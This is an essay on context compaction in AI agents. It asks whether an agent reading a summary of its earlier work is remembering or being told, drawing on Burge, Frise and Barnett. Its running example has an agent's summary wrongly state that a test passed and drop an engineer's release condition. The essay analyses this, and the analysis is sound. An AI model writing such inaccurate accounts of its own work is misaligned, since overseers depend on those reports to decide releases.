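# Self-written and externally written summaries as an AI agent's memory or as testimony

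## What a compacted history is and who can write it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps. It calls tools such as a code editor or a search engine, reads what they return, and decides what to do next. Long tasks produce more text than the model can take in at once, so the software around it periodically has a model write a short summary of the work so far and removes most of the original record from view. The agent then continues from the summary. Engineers call this compaction. Reading such a summary might be a way of remembering the work, or closer to hearing about it from somebody else. Which it is may also depend on whether the summary was written by the agent itself, a separate run of the same model, or another model.

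Suppose an agent is repairing a payment service that charges some customers twice. The fix changes the database layout, so the existing records must be converted (a migration). Over several hours the agent reads the code, writes the fix, tests the migration on a copy of the data, and exchanges messages with Dana, the engineer in charge of releases. Then its history reaches the limit and a summary replaces it. The summary contains the line "I ran the migration test and it passed; Dana approved the release." The test log and Dana's message are no longer in the agent's context, and its next step is to release the fix to live customers.

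### Why the history has to shrink

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can draw on when it generates a response, including the response itself. Most of Anthropic's current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000.

At each turn, the model receives the whole preceding history and any new input, such as a message from Dana or the output of a test. Its reply then becomes part of the history for the next turn. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, do not change while it works. At step 200, the agent's only record of steps 1 to 199 is therefore the text of those steps and any files it saved along the way. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) represents the agent's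 choice of action as $a_t = \pi(o_t, m_t, Q)$. Here $o_t$ is what the agent observes, including the part of the history visible to it, $m_t$ is anything it retrieves from a memory store, and $Q$ is the task. A compaction summary could belong to $o_t$ as a shortened history or to $m_t$ as a retrieved memory.

The window is a hard limit, since Anthropic's servers reject longer inputs. Agents do reach such limits. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that a single run of some recent benchmarks produces several hundred thousand tokens on average. Shortening the history well before the window is full can also help, because models become less accurate and worse at finding what they need as it fills, an effect engineers call context rot. Long histories also make each new token slower to produce.

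### What happens at a compaction

The surrounding software counts tokens and starts a compaction when the count crosses a threshold. Salle and colleagues put the usual threshold at 90 to 95 per cent of the window. Anthropic's *Compaction* describes one automatic version that starts at 150,000 tokens unless the developer chooses another figure.

A model then receives the history with an instruction to summarize it. Cim, Topcu and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving*, express this as

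$$\hat{H}_t = \text{LLM}_{\text{compact}}(H_t \oplus p_c)$$

where $H_t$ is the history, $p_c$ is the instruction, $\oplus$ joins the two, and $\hat{H}_t$ is the summary that replaces the history. The reduction is severe. With four openly available models, they found that a history of about 98,000 tokens shrank to about 3,000 on average, while one of about 2,000 tokens shrank to about 1,000, so a longer history loses a larger share of itself. The outcome is also partly a matter of chance: the same history with the same instruction gave a different summary on every call.

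Next the software drops the older turns and assembles a much shorter context, normally made up of the fixed prompt (the standing instructions that open every request), the summary and, in many systems, the last few turns word for word. Designs differ in what they exempt from summarizing. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute, keeps the original task messages as well as the standing instructions, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. In the setup that Salle and colleagues tested, the software also drops the user's original task message, so the agent keeps only what the summary restates of it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes keeping the latest turns intact as an option, while OpenClaw's *Compaction*, the documentation of another agent program, describes it as standard behaviour. The agent may therefore still have Dana's exact words after the compaction if her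 approval was among the last few messages, but if she gave it two hours earlier, the agent has only the summary's version.

Compaction need not delete the old history. UK AISI's tool stores all of it and changes only what the model receives. Salle and colleagues tried a variant that saved the full history to a file and put the file's location in the summary. An agent with such a file could look up the test log if it saw a reason to.

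On a long task, compaction happens repeatedly. When Salle and colleagues set the threshold low, at 160,000 tokens, one OpenAI model averaged about 15 compactions per run and another about 28. Each later summary drew on the one before it. By the tenth compaction, the line about the migration test may be a restatement of an earlier restatement, and the model may have written it without ever having the log in its context.

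Some compacted histories are not readable prose. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes an encrypted item that carries the earlier state and reasoning forward and is not meant for people to interpret. It is less clear whether such an item informs the agent in the way a sentence does. The comparison with notes and diaries fits best when the summary is ordinary text.

### Four possible authors

The acting instance is the most common author of the summary. An instance is one running conversation or task of a model, and many can run on the same weights at once. When the history reaches the threshold, the software inserts a request for a summary, and the agent writes one as its next reply. It can see its full history, including the users' messages, the tool results and its own earlier replies. It may also see its private reasoning, which many current models produce before they answer and which users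 mostly do not see.

Even the acting instance is partly rereading a transcript when it summarizes its work. It reads the log of the migration test as text in its context window, just as a stranger would. Providers often store the intermediate computations for text that a model has already processed, but that only saves computation, because the same text would yield the same values again. The acting instance may also have its private reasoning, which a stranger might lack, but not every model keeps it. By default, models that OpenAI released before GPT-5.6 do not receive their own reasoning from earlier turns. Some older Claude models likewise keep reasoning only for the turn in progress, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. For those Claude models, a long run of tool calls counts as a single turn, so the reasoning is lost when a person sends a new message. If the agent ran on one of these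 older models, judged the test adequate and then received a message from Dana, it would no longer have the reasoning behind that judgement when it wrote the summary.

A separate call to the same model can write the summary instead. *Compaction*, from Amazon's AWS documentation, describes two methods. In the newer one, the server makes one call to the model that the developer names and returns the summary as a signed block, which replaces the old messages in a later request. The signature lets the server reject a block that someone has altered, but it doesn't guarantee that the summary was accurate. The summarizing call uses the same weights as the agent and can receive the same text, but it carried out none of the steps. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on recent Claude models, each piece of private reasoning is tied to the instructions, tools and messages that preceded it.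 The summarizing call can therefore use the agent's reasoning if it receives the conversation intact, but not if it receives the history as a transcript under new standing instructions.

This author may differ little from the acting instance, since in both cases the model processes the history with an added instruction. The line is blurred in practice. The prompt that Salle and colleagues used for self-written summaries describes the model as an assistant whose job is summarizing conversations. Two other designs separate author and agent further. Anthropic lets developers run the summary in the background while the agent keeps working, so for a while one call does the task and another describes it. Cim and colleagues split the history into blocks and gave each block to a separate call, so the combined summary has many authors. Each call could read everything up to the end of its block but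 nothing after it. If Dana gave her approval in the third block and withdrew it in the fifth, the call that recorded the approval had no access to the withdrawal.

A different model may also write the summary, usually because it is cheaper. UK AISI's tool uses the acting model by default but accepts another, and the example in its documentation is the small model GPT-5 mini. Salle and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, summarize for larger models from both Anthropic and OpenAI. A different model can read the visible record, but often not the reasoning. Anthropic sends reasoning out only in encrypted form, which the model that produced it and certain others can use. Claude Opus 5.5 cannot read the reasoning of Claude Fable 5.1, and when it takes over a conversation, the server leaves that reasoning out. Claude Fable 5.2 can read Opus 5.5's reasoning, so changing models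 does not always lose it. OpenAI allows reasoning to be reused only within one family of models. Developers can ask Anthropic for a readable version of the reasoning, but that is itself a summary written by yet another model. Suppose the agent tested the migration on a small sample because the full test would have taken all night, and noted this only in its reasoning. An outside summarizer would see a test and a passing result, and could honestly write "it passed".

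The last possible writer is another instance that shared the work. Hu and colleagues note that the history visible to one agent may include other agents' contributions, a shared workspace and parts of their reasoning, depending on the design. One instance might edit the payment code while a second runs the tests and then writes the summary for both. The second instance would know the tests firsthand but the editing only from the files and messages it had seen. The summary would be partly self-written and partly external, and the "I" in it could refer to either instance. This arrangement seems less common than the others, at least as a ready-made way to compact a history.

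For the payment agent, the differences come to this:

| Author of the summary | Test log | Dana's message | The agent's private reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The acting instance | In view | In view | In view if the system keeps reasoning from earlier turns |
| A separate call to the same model | In view | In view | Usable if the system keeps it and the call receives the original conversation intact |
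| A different model | In view | In view | Often missing; some pairs of models can share it |
| Another instance that shared the work | In view if it ran the test or shares the workspace | In view if it shares the conversation | Usually missing; it has its own reasoning instead |

The table assumes a first compaction, when the log and the message still exist. It also describes only the author. The reader, the agent that resumes work, is in much the same position in all four rows, because it has the line about the test but no longer has the history behind it.

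### Memory, testimony and warrant

Engineers use "memory" for nearly anything an agent can store and read back. Hu and colleagues divide it into factual memory (what the agent has learned about its users and surroundings), experiential memory (know-how from past tasks) and working memory (what it is handling in the current task). In this usage, a compaction summary is memory no matter who wrote it, so calling it memory leaves open whether reading it is remembering.

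The everyday notion of memory is narrower. Remembering an event means recalling something one lived through, such as starting the test and waiting for the result. Remembering a fact means retaining information, often after forgetting the occasion of learning it. Many people, for example, know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but could not say when they learned it. In both cases, the person acquired something earlier and has kept it since.

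In philosophy, testimony is any statement by which someone tells a reader or listener that something is so, including a colleague's casual remark as well as a witness's sworn statement. If Dana learns from the agent that the test passed, she learns it by testimony.

Warrant is whatever makes a belief reasonable to hold, including support that the believer cannot state. The person who knows about Canberra has warrant for the belief despite having long forgotten the lesson. Before the compaction, the agent's warrant for believing that the test passed came from the log. If reading the summary is a kind of remembering, the log may still support the belief although the agent can no longer produce it. If reading the summary is a kind of being told, the author's competence and honesty matter, and the agent may need some reason to believe the author has both.

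### Trust and continuity

The summary raises a question of trust and a question of continuity, which are easy to confuse. The first is how far the agent may rely on the line about the test when it decides whether to release the fix. The second is whether the agent that resumes is the same one that ran the test, so that the summary's "I" is true of it.

For people, whether a note is reliable and whether the reader wrote it are separate questions. A nurse starting a night shift can rely on the day nurse's notes without being the day nurse. Someone who finds a page they wrote during a high fever is still the person who wrote it, but has good reason to doubt every line. Agents can be in either position. A stronger model might summarize the history more accurately than the acting agent would, which would give the reader more reason to trust the summary but no more reason to think that the reader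 ran the test. The acting agent might also misread the log and write "passed" for a test that failed.

The questions of continuity and trust can still bear on each other. Someone who thinks that memory preserves a belief's original warrant, but only within the same believer, will want to settle continuity before judging the summary's worth. That premise is substantial and needs its own argument. The release decision depends on trust, because if the migration test really failed, customers will suffer whichever agent "I" refers to. Continuity matters more for other questions, such as whether a promise the agent made to Dana before the compaction still binds the agent that comes after it.

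## Arguments that memory preserves the reasons behind a belief

Few philosophers think people should give up everything they know but cannot remember learning, such as the capital of Australia. One explanation of why people may keep these beliefs is that memory preserves a belief's warrant along with the belief. The philosopher Tyler Burge defended a version of this idea in *Content Preservation* (1993), starting with mathematical proof.

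### Why a long proof relies on memory

Burge begins with Descartes's remark that someone who finishes a long deduction can know that the last step follows from the first without holding all the steps in mind together. They only remember having gone through the steps.

Suppose a mathematician proves a lemma $L$ in the morning, shows in the afternoon that $L$ implies a theorem $T$, and concludes that $T$ is true. The argument seems to be

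$$L, \quad L \rightarrow T, \quad \text{therefore } T.$$

But by the afternoon, the mathematician no longer has the proof of $L$ in mind. Perhaps the argument really starts from "I remember proving $L$" and "what I remember proving is usually true". In that case, every theorem with a long proof would rest partly on facts about someone's past and on the reliability of human memory.

Burge denies that the proof needs these premises. He writes that memory supplies the steps of the proof themselves and preserves them "together with their judgmental force" (quoted in David Christensen and Hilary Kornblith, *Testimony, Memory and the Limits of the A Priori*, 1997). The mathematician recalls $L$ as already accepted and ready to use. Burge calls memory in this role purely preservative.

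Burge argues that all reasoning takes time, so even in a two-line inference the reasoner has to remember the first line while reaching the second. If the mere possibility of a memory slip meant that a proof needed a premise about memory, all reasoning would need one, including any reasoning that used the new premise. Burge therefore distinguishes relying on memory from using premises about memory, which a reasoner needs only in special cases, such as when there is a particular reason to doubt a recollection.

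The mathematician must then have a right to rely on memory without being able to defend it. Burge calls this kind of warrant entitlement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)*, a justification in his sense consists of reasons a person has, but a person can have an entitlement without understanding it or even having access to it. Children, for example, are entitled to trust their eyes without knowing how vision works.

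The payment agent could also reason in either way. It could treat "the test passed" as a settled step and go on to the release, or it could reason that its context contains a summary with this line, that such summaries are usually accurate, and that the test therefore probably passed. If reading the summary is a case of purely preservative memory, then by Burge's argument the agent may reason in the first way.

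### From remembering to being told

Burge extends the argument from memory to testimony through his Acceptance Principle. Under this principle, a person is entitled to accept as true anything they understand that a source presents as true, unless there are stronger reasons not to. Matthen notes in *Is Memory Preservation?* that Burge applies the principle to both memory and testimony.

The argument for the principle has three steps. Intelligible speech or writing indicates thought, thought of this kind indicates a rational source, and one can rely on a rational source to present the truth, other things being equal. A hearer therefore does not have to collect evidence about the speaker before believing what they say. Burge compares hearing the words to remembering a step in a proof, because hearing lets content pass between minds much as memory lets it pass between times.

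In 1993 Burge also claimed that some beliefs from testimony are warranted a priori, meaning that sense experience contributes nothing to their warrant. Christensen and Kornblith object that hearing the words is part of what justifies the belief. Suppose Mary tells Ben that there is a stop sign on the corner. If Ben learns that he hallucinated her remark, he loses his justification. But someone who learned that he had hallucinated a diagram while working out Pythagoras's theorem would keep his justification, because the proof would still be good. Christensen and Kornblith also compare Ben's hearing the time from Mary with his reading it off a clock. In both cases he perceives a conventional sign and forms a belief without conscious inference, and Christensen and Kornblith find no difference in what perception contributes.

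Burge's reply, *Interlocution, Perception, and Memory* (1997), bases the entitlement to believe what one is told on a conceptual relation between assertion, reason and truth. A clock asserts nothing, so on this account Ben's trust in Mary has a kind of support that his trust in the clock lacks. According to Graham's *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori* (2018), Burge had given up the a priori claim by 2011 but still held that a hearer needs no prior argument for the speaker's reliability. The retraction makes little difference to the payment agent's case, because its beliefs about the log and Dana's message were empirical from the start.

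It is less clear whether a summarizer is a rational source. Burge's wider phrase, "rational sources, or resources for reason", which Christensen and Kornblith quote, covers memory and perception as well as other people. Graham includes Burge's 1998 paper "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" in the same series of work. That paper's topic involves a machine, but a computer proof is only partly comparable to a summary. A proof is either valid or not, whereas a summarizer must also judge what to leave out. An entitlement to accept a computer's proof would therefore extend more easily to a test result that software copied into the summary than to a model's account of what Dana meant.

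In *Testimony and A Priori Knowledge* (2007), Albert Casullo argues that Burge should stop comparing testimony to preservative memory, because the comparison creates a tension between his accounts of testimonial warrant and testimonial knowledge. Memory and testimony do seem to differ when the original belief was unwarranted. Preservative memory cannot give a lucky guess a warrant it never had, but under the Acceptance Principle, a hearer with no reason for suspicion is entitled to believe a speaker who was only guessing.

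### Preservationism as a general principle

Burge's argument from proof covers a single stretch of reasoning. Most beliefs sit unused for long periods between the occasion of learning and the occasion of use, and he later extended the view to these too. Frise (2016), in *Preservationism in the Epistemology of Memory*, gives a general statement. If a subject $S$ formed a justified belief that $p$ at time $t_1$ and retains a belief that $p$ in memory until a later time $t_2$, then the belief is prima facie justified at $t_2$. In symbols,

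$$J(S,p,t_1) \wedge R(S,p,t_1,t_2) \Rightarrow J_{\text{pf}}(S,p,t_2)$$

where $J$ stands for justified belief, $R$ for retention in memory, and $J_{\text{pf}}$ for prima facie justification, which is enough as long as $S$ has no reason for doubt. Frise believes that there are such things as fainting goats but cannot recall how he learned it. Preservationism explains why he may go on believing it.

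Preservationism has supporters who disagree about much else. Process reliabilists, such as Alvin Goldman, hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. They can defend preservationism by arguing that memory is conditionally reliable, meaning that a belief that was true when stored is usually true when recalled. Frise warns against confusing preservationism with anti-generativism, the claim that memory can never create justification. Some philosophers call both "preservationism", and most of the published criticism concerns anti-generativism.

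Condition $R$ is the doubtful one for the payment agent. At $t_1$ the agent read the log and had good reason to believe that the test passed. Its weights did not change afterwards, so only the text in its context carried the belief to $t_2$. Preservationism applies if keeping such text counts as retaining a belief in memory, but the principle does not settle whether it counts.

### Whether memory keeps the same content

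Christensen and Kornblith doubt that human memory preserves beliefs the way a filing cabinet preserves records. Psychologists divide remembering into encoding, storage and retrieval, and a person's interests and other beliefs shape all three. To show that this affects warrant, they describe two people who remember that the Vikings reached North America before Columbus. Both have forgotten the good reasons they once had. Sophie still has the belief only because it fits with what she learned in an excellent course on the Vikings. Sam still has it only because it fits with a crackpot's book, which credits the Vikings with inventing the light bulb but takes no position on Columbus. Christensen and Kornblith judge that Sophie's belief is justified and Sam's is not. If they are right, warrant at $t_2$ depends on what sustained the belief as well as on how it began.

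They also ask about Annie, who remembers Pythagoras's theorem but not whether she proved it or took a teacher's word for it. Graham, citing the 1997 paper, says that on Burge's view preservative memory is neutral and keeps whatever kind of warrant the belief originally had. Annie's warrant then depends on a history she cannot recover. Christensen and Kornblith foresaw this answer and expected it to put off anyone who ties justification to what a person can currently access.

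The answer also doesn't explain how a reconstructive process could preserve anything. Lawlor (2002), in *Memory, Anaphora, and Content Preservation*, sides with Burge but argues that his view needs a mechanism, and suggests what she calls anaphoric thinking. In language, anaphora is the way a pronoun takes its reference from an earlier expression, as "she" does in "Dana read the log and then she replied". Lawlor proposes that thought preserves content in a comparable way, which is part of the mind's basic design and does not require mental pronouns. She concludes that the analogy between memory and testimony has limits.

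Something similar may happen in an agent's context. Before compaction, the agent can write "the test above passed", and the phrase refers to a log that is still in the context. Compaction removes the log, and the phrase is then no longer connected to it unless the summary includes something like the location of the saved file.

Matthen raises a problem that would remain even if memory fixed content perfectly. He once believed that Rob Feenie was the executive chef at a restaurant called Lumière. A friend then tells him that somebody else now has the job. Matthen has forgotten nothing, but he now believes that Feenie used to be the chef. He concludes that memory preserves a trace, which the mind combines with further information to construct a belief suited to the present. He agrees with Burge that a rememberer need not add a premise about the reliability of memory, but he thinks the rememberer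 does need other premises, such as one about whether anything has changed since.

### When the original reasons are gone

Frise accepts that memory stores beliefs but thinks preservationism faces a dilemma. He imagines Smith, who formed a justified belief weeks ago and has forgotten the evidence, and a duplicate of Smith who has just come into existence with the same beliefs and experiences but no past. If the duplicate's belief is unjustified, two people with identical minds differ in justification, which many philosophers find hard to accept. If it is justified, preservationism cannot explain why, and a simpler theory might explain both cases.

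Smith's duplicate is easy to build in software. Someone could start a new instance with the same weights as the payment agent and a summary of work that no agent ever did, including the same line about the migration test. Under preservationism, the payment agent's belief could be warranted but the new instance's could not, and neither could tell from the text alone which one it was.

Frise's next case seems to me to matter most in practice.

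Suppose Brown learned a fact from a textbook called *United States History*, forgot the source, and now discovers that the book is mostly false. If this removes her justification for believing the fact, she loses it because of news that, as far as she can tell, has nothing to do with her belief, while a twin who learned the same fact from *American History* would keep hers. If Brown's justification survives, she is justified in keeping a belief that nobody could now reasonably form on the same evidence, and only because she has forgotten where it came from.

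An agent could easily face Brown's situation. Suppose the company announces that one of its two test servers has been reporting passes for tests that never ran. If the payment agent has only the summary "the migration test passed" instead of the full history, it can't check which server it used and should run the test again. It could have checked if the summary had included the server's name.

Frise's remaining dilemma concerns Black, who tries and fails to recall something he still believes. If his justification stays as strong as before, he is better justified than someone who recalls the fact dimly, which seems wrong. If it weakens, Frise argues, rival theories explain the change more simply.

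In *Memory and epistemic conservatism*, McGrath (2007) argues against a broader form of preservationism, on which a belief that was irrational at the start also stays irrational. In one example, a father believes that Hannibal fought in the third Punic War because his six-year-old son told him so, and he has since forgotten the source. The belief is false and he should never have formed it. But from his present point of view, he has no more reason to drop it than to drop the rest of what he knows about ancient history. McGrath concludes that merely having a belief gives a person some reason to keep it, a view called epistemic conservatism. This view conflicts only with the broader principle's claim that irrational beliefs stay irrational. Frise points out that conservatism entails preservationism in his own narrower sense, because anyone with a justified belief has a belief.

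Conservatism would be a risky rule for a long-running agent. If the first summary wrongly recorded a pass, each later summary could repeat the error, and conservatism would each time give the agent some reason to keep believing it simply because it already did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Memory* quotes Alexander Jackson's slogan for the opposing view, "garbage in, garbage out". McGrath could answer that an agent with no sign of the error is not irrational. That may be so, but Dana would still have no good evidence that the migration works.

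### Whether memory can add support

Jennifer Lackey and others argue that memory can generate justification as well as preserve it. *The Generationist Turn in the Epistemology of Memory* (Wang and Michaelian, 2026) illustrates one of Lackey's arguments with a man who reads in a reliable encyclopedia that Grenoble is in the Alps. He has been told, wrongly, that the encyclopedia is unreliable, so his belief is not justified overall. Years later he has forgotten the warning but still remembers the fact, and now his belief is justified. Thomas Senor replies that memory only preserved support that the warning had been blocking.

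Lackey's other argument uses information that a person took in without noticing. A speaker sees a colleague in the audience but is too absorbed in the talk to form the belief that the colleague is there. When asked that evening who was there, the speaker remembers the colleague and forms the belief for the first time. Kengo Miyazono and Uku Tooming answer that the speaker already had good reason for the belief during the talk, so memory produced the belief but not the support for it. They think memory does generate support in other cases. A footballer who fell after a shot and lost sight of the ball may remember its whole flight, because memory fills the gap on the principle that objects move continuously.

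Wang and Michaelian judge that what they call generationism, the view that memory can add justification, is now dominant, and that recent defences of the older view that it cannot are scarce. This does not count against Frise's formulation of preservationism, since memory could both keep old support and create new support.

### Three entries in a summary

An agent writing a summary can copy, reword and infer. Suppose a fuller version of the payment agent's self-written summary contains three entries. The first, "48 passed, 0 failed", is copied from the last line of the test log. The second, "Dana approved the release", rewords Dana's message, "Fine to ship it once the backup is done". The third, "Next: release the fix to live customers", is an inference, since the agent had not decided on a next step before it wrote the summary.

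The copied test result preserves the content exactly. The agent had read the result and believed it on good grounds, so if text can serve as memory at all, this is the easiest case for preservationism. But copying alone is not enough. If the log also contained a warning that the agent overlooked, and the summary reproduced it, the resumed agent would form a belief it never had before, like Lackey's speaker. Matthen's point about change over time also applies, because the result describes the migration as it was when the test ran. If the agent edited the migration afterwards, the entry still supports "the migration passed" but not "the migration works".

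The paraphrased approval is a harder case. A paraphrase can preserve content. If Dana had written "I approve the release", the entry would have kept what the agent learned, and the belief would still have rested on her word. But her actual message had to be interpreted using the surrounding messages, which showed whether she meant the release or a test build. Burge, as Graham explains, distinguishes words that a competent reader can understand without context from words such as "it", which depend on context. The summary records only one reading, and compaction removes the messages that could have corrected it.

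The paraphrase also drops Dana's condition. Sven Bernecker and Thomas Grundmann argue that losing detail can sometimes improve a belief. In their example, someone who was unreliable about the exact colours of a colleague's tie may later remember only that it had a pattern, and this vaguer belief is more likely to be true. It follows from the original belief, as $p$ follows from $p \wedge q$. But the agent had warrant only for $b \rightarrow r$ (if the backup is done, the release may go ahead), and the summary reduces this to $r$, which does not follow from it. Since the belief at $t_2$ is different and stronger, preservationism does not support it.

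The agent had no earlier belief about the next step for the summary to preserve. The summary may preserve the premises, but the agent inferred the next step while writing, so that conclusion is only as good as the inference. The inference was bad because it ignored the backup. At the next compaction, the same entry will look like a long-held belief. Preservationism would then count it as justified only if the original inference had been sound, whereas conservatism would give it some justification regardless.

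### How much depends on the author

Who wrote the summary makes little difference to the reliability of the copied result. A different model, or a short script that extracts the last line of the log, would have produced the same characters, and would have produced "3 failed" if the log had ended that way. The reliabilist defence of preservationism requires only that true inputs yield true outputs. An outside summarizer can meet that requirement, and an agent that leaves out the conditions attached to approvals fails it even when summarizing its own work. Experiments are needed to determine how often each kind of summarizer fails.

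An outside summarizer without access to the agent's private reasoning is at a disadvantage, because the agent noted the small test sample only there. But giving the summarizer that reasoning would remove the disadvantage, and the summary would still be externally written.

Burge's later work adds a condition about the self. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a reasoner can simply rely on an earlier step only if memory marks the step as the reasoner's own. Otherwise the reasoner has to acquire the warrant again. A mathematician who finds $L$ on a colleague's blackboard may be entitled to accept it, but cannot carry on as though she had proved it herself. The condition concerns who took the step, who may not be the one who wrote it down. An outside summarizer can write "I ran the test", but that does not make the reader the one who ran it. A self-written summary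 may also fail the condition if the agent that resumes is not the one that wrote it. Bernecker, in *Précis of memory* (2010), holds that memory depends only contingently on personal identity, which would make a strict version of this condition harder to defend.

Even if an externally written summary cannot count as the agent's own memory, Burge's Acceptance Principle may still entitle the agent to believe it. On Burge's view, authorship matters most for the next step that the summary's writer inferred. If the agent wrote "Next: release the fix" and the same agent resumes, the entry could be the remembered conclusion of its own reasoning. If another model wrote it, the entry is closer to advice, because the agent never drew that conclusion. Other philosophers would treat even a self-written note as evidence of what its author believed, as with a diary.

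## Arguments that a note to oneself is testimony

The philosopher David Barnett, in *Is Memory Merely Testimony from One's Former Self?* (2015), thinks that reading one's own diary is like hearing from another person, but that remembering is not like reading a diary. He starts with a detective who concludes from some clues that Professor Plum committed a murder. Later the detective tells the chief of police that it was Plum, without going over the clues again. Whether the detective's belief is justified still seems to depend on whether the clues were good evidence. But the chief has never seen them, so whether he should believe the report seems to depend on what he knows about the detective.

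In a sequel set years later, the detective has forgotten both the clues and the conclusion, and he reads in his old diary that it was Plum. Although he studied the clues himself, he now has only a statement and whatever he knows about its author, just as the chief did. The payment agent seems to be in a similar position after a compaction, when it has the line "I ran the migration test and it passed" but no log.

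### What a hearer learns first

Barnett defends a theory of testimony that he calls naive because many people find it natural before they study the subject. On this theory, when someone tells you that $p$, you first learn only that they said so. This gives you a good reason to believe $p$ if you are justified in thinking that the speaker is sincere and reliable. That justification could come from the speaker's track record or, as Burge holds, be a default entitlement. Either way, it does not depend on whether the speaker had good reasons.

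On the transmission view, by contrast, the speaker's own reasons can justify the hearer's belief. Barnett attributes this view to David Owens and Frederick Schmitt, and thinks Burge is most naturally read as holding it too. If the payment agent tells Dana that the test passed, a transmission theorist can say that the log justifies her belief even though she has never opened it. On the naive theory, only her grounds for trusting the agent can justify it.

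To decide between them, Barnett describes a case he calls Two Sources. Sherlock tells you that $p$, and Clouseau tells you that $q$, an unrelated claim. Sherlock is reliable and has good reasons, while Clouseau is unreliable and has none. Your evidence doesn't favour either man, and you believe both. The transmission view implies that your belief in $p$ can be justified while your belief in $q$ is not.

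Barnett argues that this verdict leads to irrational advice. Write $B$ for believing, $W$ for withholding belief and $O$ for what one ought to do. His two premises are

$$O(\neg Bq) \rightarrow O(Wq)$$

$$O\neg(Bp \wedge Wq)$$

The first premise holds because anyone who considers $q$ must either believe it or withhold belief. The second holds because believing Sherlock and doubting Clouseau would mean favouring one of two equally credible witnesses for no reason. Suppose you ought to believe $p$ and ought not to believe $q$. The first premise then implies that you ought to withhold belief from $q$. So you ought to believe $p$ while withholding belief from $q$, which the second premise rules out.

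A transmission theorist could answer that a justified belief need not be rational. Owens allows for a separate dimension of rationality on which the transmission view is false. He also stresses that a belief taken from Sherlock has reasons behind it, even if the hearer cannot access them. Barnett replies that separating justification from rationality undermines the main argument for the transmission view, which is that testimony is like memory, because he thinks memory requires no such separation.

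### Why remembering is different

In a case Barnett calls Two Beliefs, you come to believe $p$ on Monday for good reasons and $q$ on Tuesday for bad ones. On Wednesday you recall both conclusions without going through the reasons. You have forgotten nothing and learned nothing relevant since.

On the diary model of memory, on Wednesday you first learn that you seem to remember $p$ and $q$. Whether you should believe them depends on your grounds for trusting your memory and your earlier judgement. Those grounds are the same for both, so the two beliefs are equally justified. Preservationism implies that they are still unequally justified, as they were when you formed them. Barnett prefers this answer, and the objection from Two Sources does not apply to it, because you still have your bad reasons for $q$ and could reasonably give up $q$ after thinking about them.

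Barnett traces the diary model back to Descartes and finds it in Roderick Chisholm, Richard Feldman and John Pollock. Pollock argues that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, so they go through a long argument a few lines at a time. By the end, he thinks, their present reasons can no longer include the opening premises. They rely instead on an apparent memory of some intermediate result.

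Barnett answers that people have beliefs, and reasons for them, even while thinking about something else. It would be odd if, after years of knowing a friend's name, you gained a new reason for believing it each time the name came to mind. If only present thoughts could serve as reasons, stored beliefs would be little more than tendencies to have certain thoughts, like sentences in a diary you carry in your pocket.

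Pollock's argument applies more strongly to an agent after compaction than before. Before compaction, the test log and the conclusion can both be in the context window, which holds far more than seven items, so the agent has less need than a person to rely on an apparent memory. After compaction, the log is gone, and the agent cannot recover it by thinking harder. The diary model therefore describes the resumed agent's position fairly well, whether or not it is a good account of people.

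### Blame for one's own notes

Someone who accepts the naive theory of testimony and preservationism about memory still has to decide whether one's own notes belong with memory or with testimony. Barnett considers a proposal people have often made to him in conversation, which he calls the responsibility account: a belief is justified if the believer is not to blame for it. If Clouseau misleads you, the fault may be entirely his, but if you reason badly, the fault is yours whether you remember the conclusion or write it in a diary and believe it again years later. One's own notes would then belong with memory, unlike other people's statements.

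Barnett argues against the responsibility account with an example called Two Entries. Years ago you believed $p$ for good reasons and $q$ for bad ones, and you wrote both in your diary along with the reasons. You have since forgotten all of it. Today you read the two conclusions, but not the pages that give the reasons, and you believe both. According to the responsibility account, only your belief in $p$ is justified. But to believe only $p$, you would have to accept one entry and doubt the other with nothing to tell them apart, which is the same problem that Two Sources raised for the transmission view.

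The payment agent could easily be in this situation. Suppose its self-written summary also contains the line "the backup finished at noon", which the agent wrote after misreading a log. It wrote the line about the migration test after reading another log carefully. Both logs are now gone. Perhaps the agent is to blame for the mistake about the backup, but that does not help it tell which line is wrong. An agent reading the same two lines in a summary by another model would be no less able to tell.

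### The reasons for which someone believes

Barnett starts his own explanation from a principle he calls Connection: if reasons justify a belief, the believer holds it for those reasons. When the detective reports to the chief that it was Plum, the detective believes this because of the clues, which he still knows even if he is not thinking about them. The chief believes it because the detective said so. The clues helped cause the chief's belief, since without them the detective would have said nothing, but they are not the chief's reasons.

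When the detective later reads his diary, he forms a belief that he did not have a moment earlier, based on what is written there. He now has the same kind of reason as the chief. Barnett therefore distinguishes memory from notes, and treats one's own notes the same way as everyone else's. He adds that the entries of a diary in constant use would count as memory if the diary really were part of someone's mind, but his argument does not settle whether any diary is.

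The positions differ over what can justify a belief in each of three situations:

| Position | Remembering | Reading one's own note | Reading someone else's note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diary model with the naive theory | Grounds for trusting one's memory | Grounds for trusting the note | Grounds for trusting the note |
| Preservationism with the transmission view | The original reasons | The writer's reasons | The writer's reasons |
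| Responsibility account | The original reasons | The original reasons | Grounds for trusting the note |
| Barnett's account | The original reasons | Grounds for trusting the note | Grounds for trusting the note |

Only the responsibility account treats one's own notes differently from other people's. A philosopher can therefore disagree with Barnett about memory or testimony and still agree that, in principle, it doesn't matter who wrote the note.

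### Could accepting a statement supply the reasons?

Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, defends a view related to the transmission view that avoids Barnett's argument. He agrees that a belief needs reasons that the believer has, but suggests that a hearer can acquire the speaker's reasons by accepting what the speaker says. If so, someone who believes Sherlock gains a reason that someone who believes Clouseau does not, so the two beliefs no longer have equal support.

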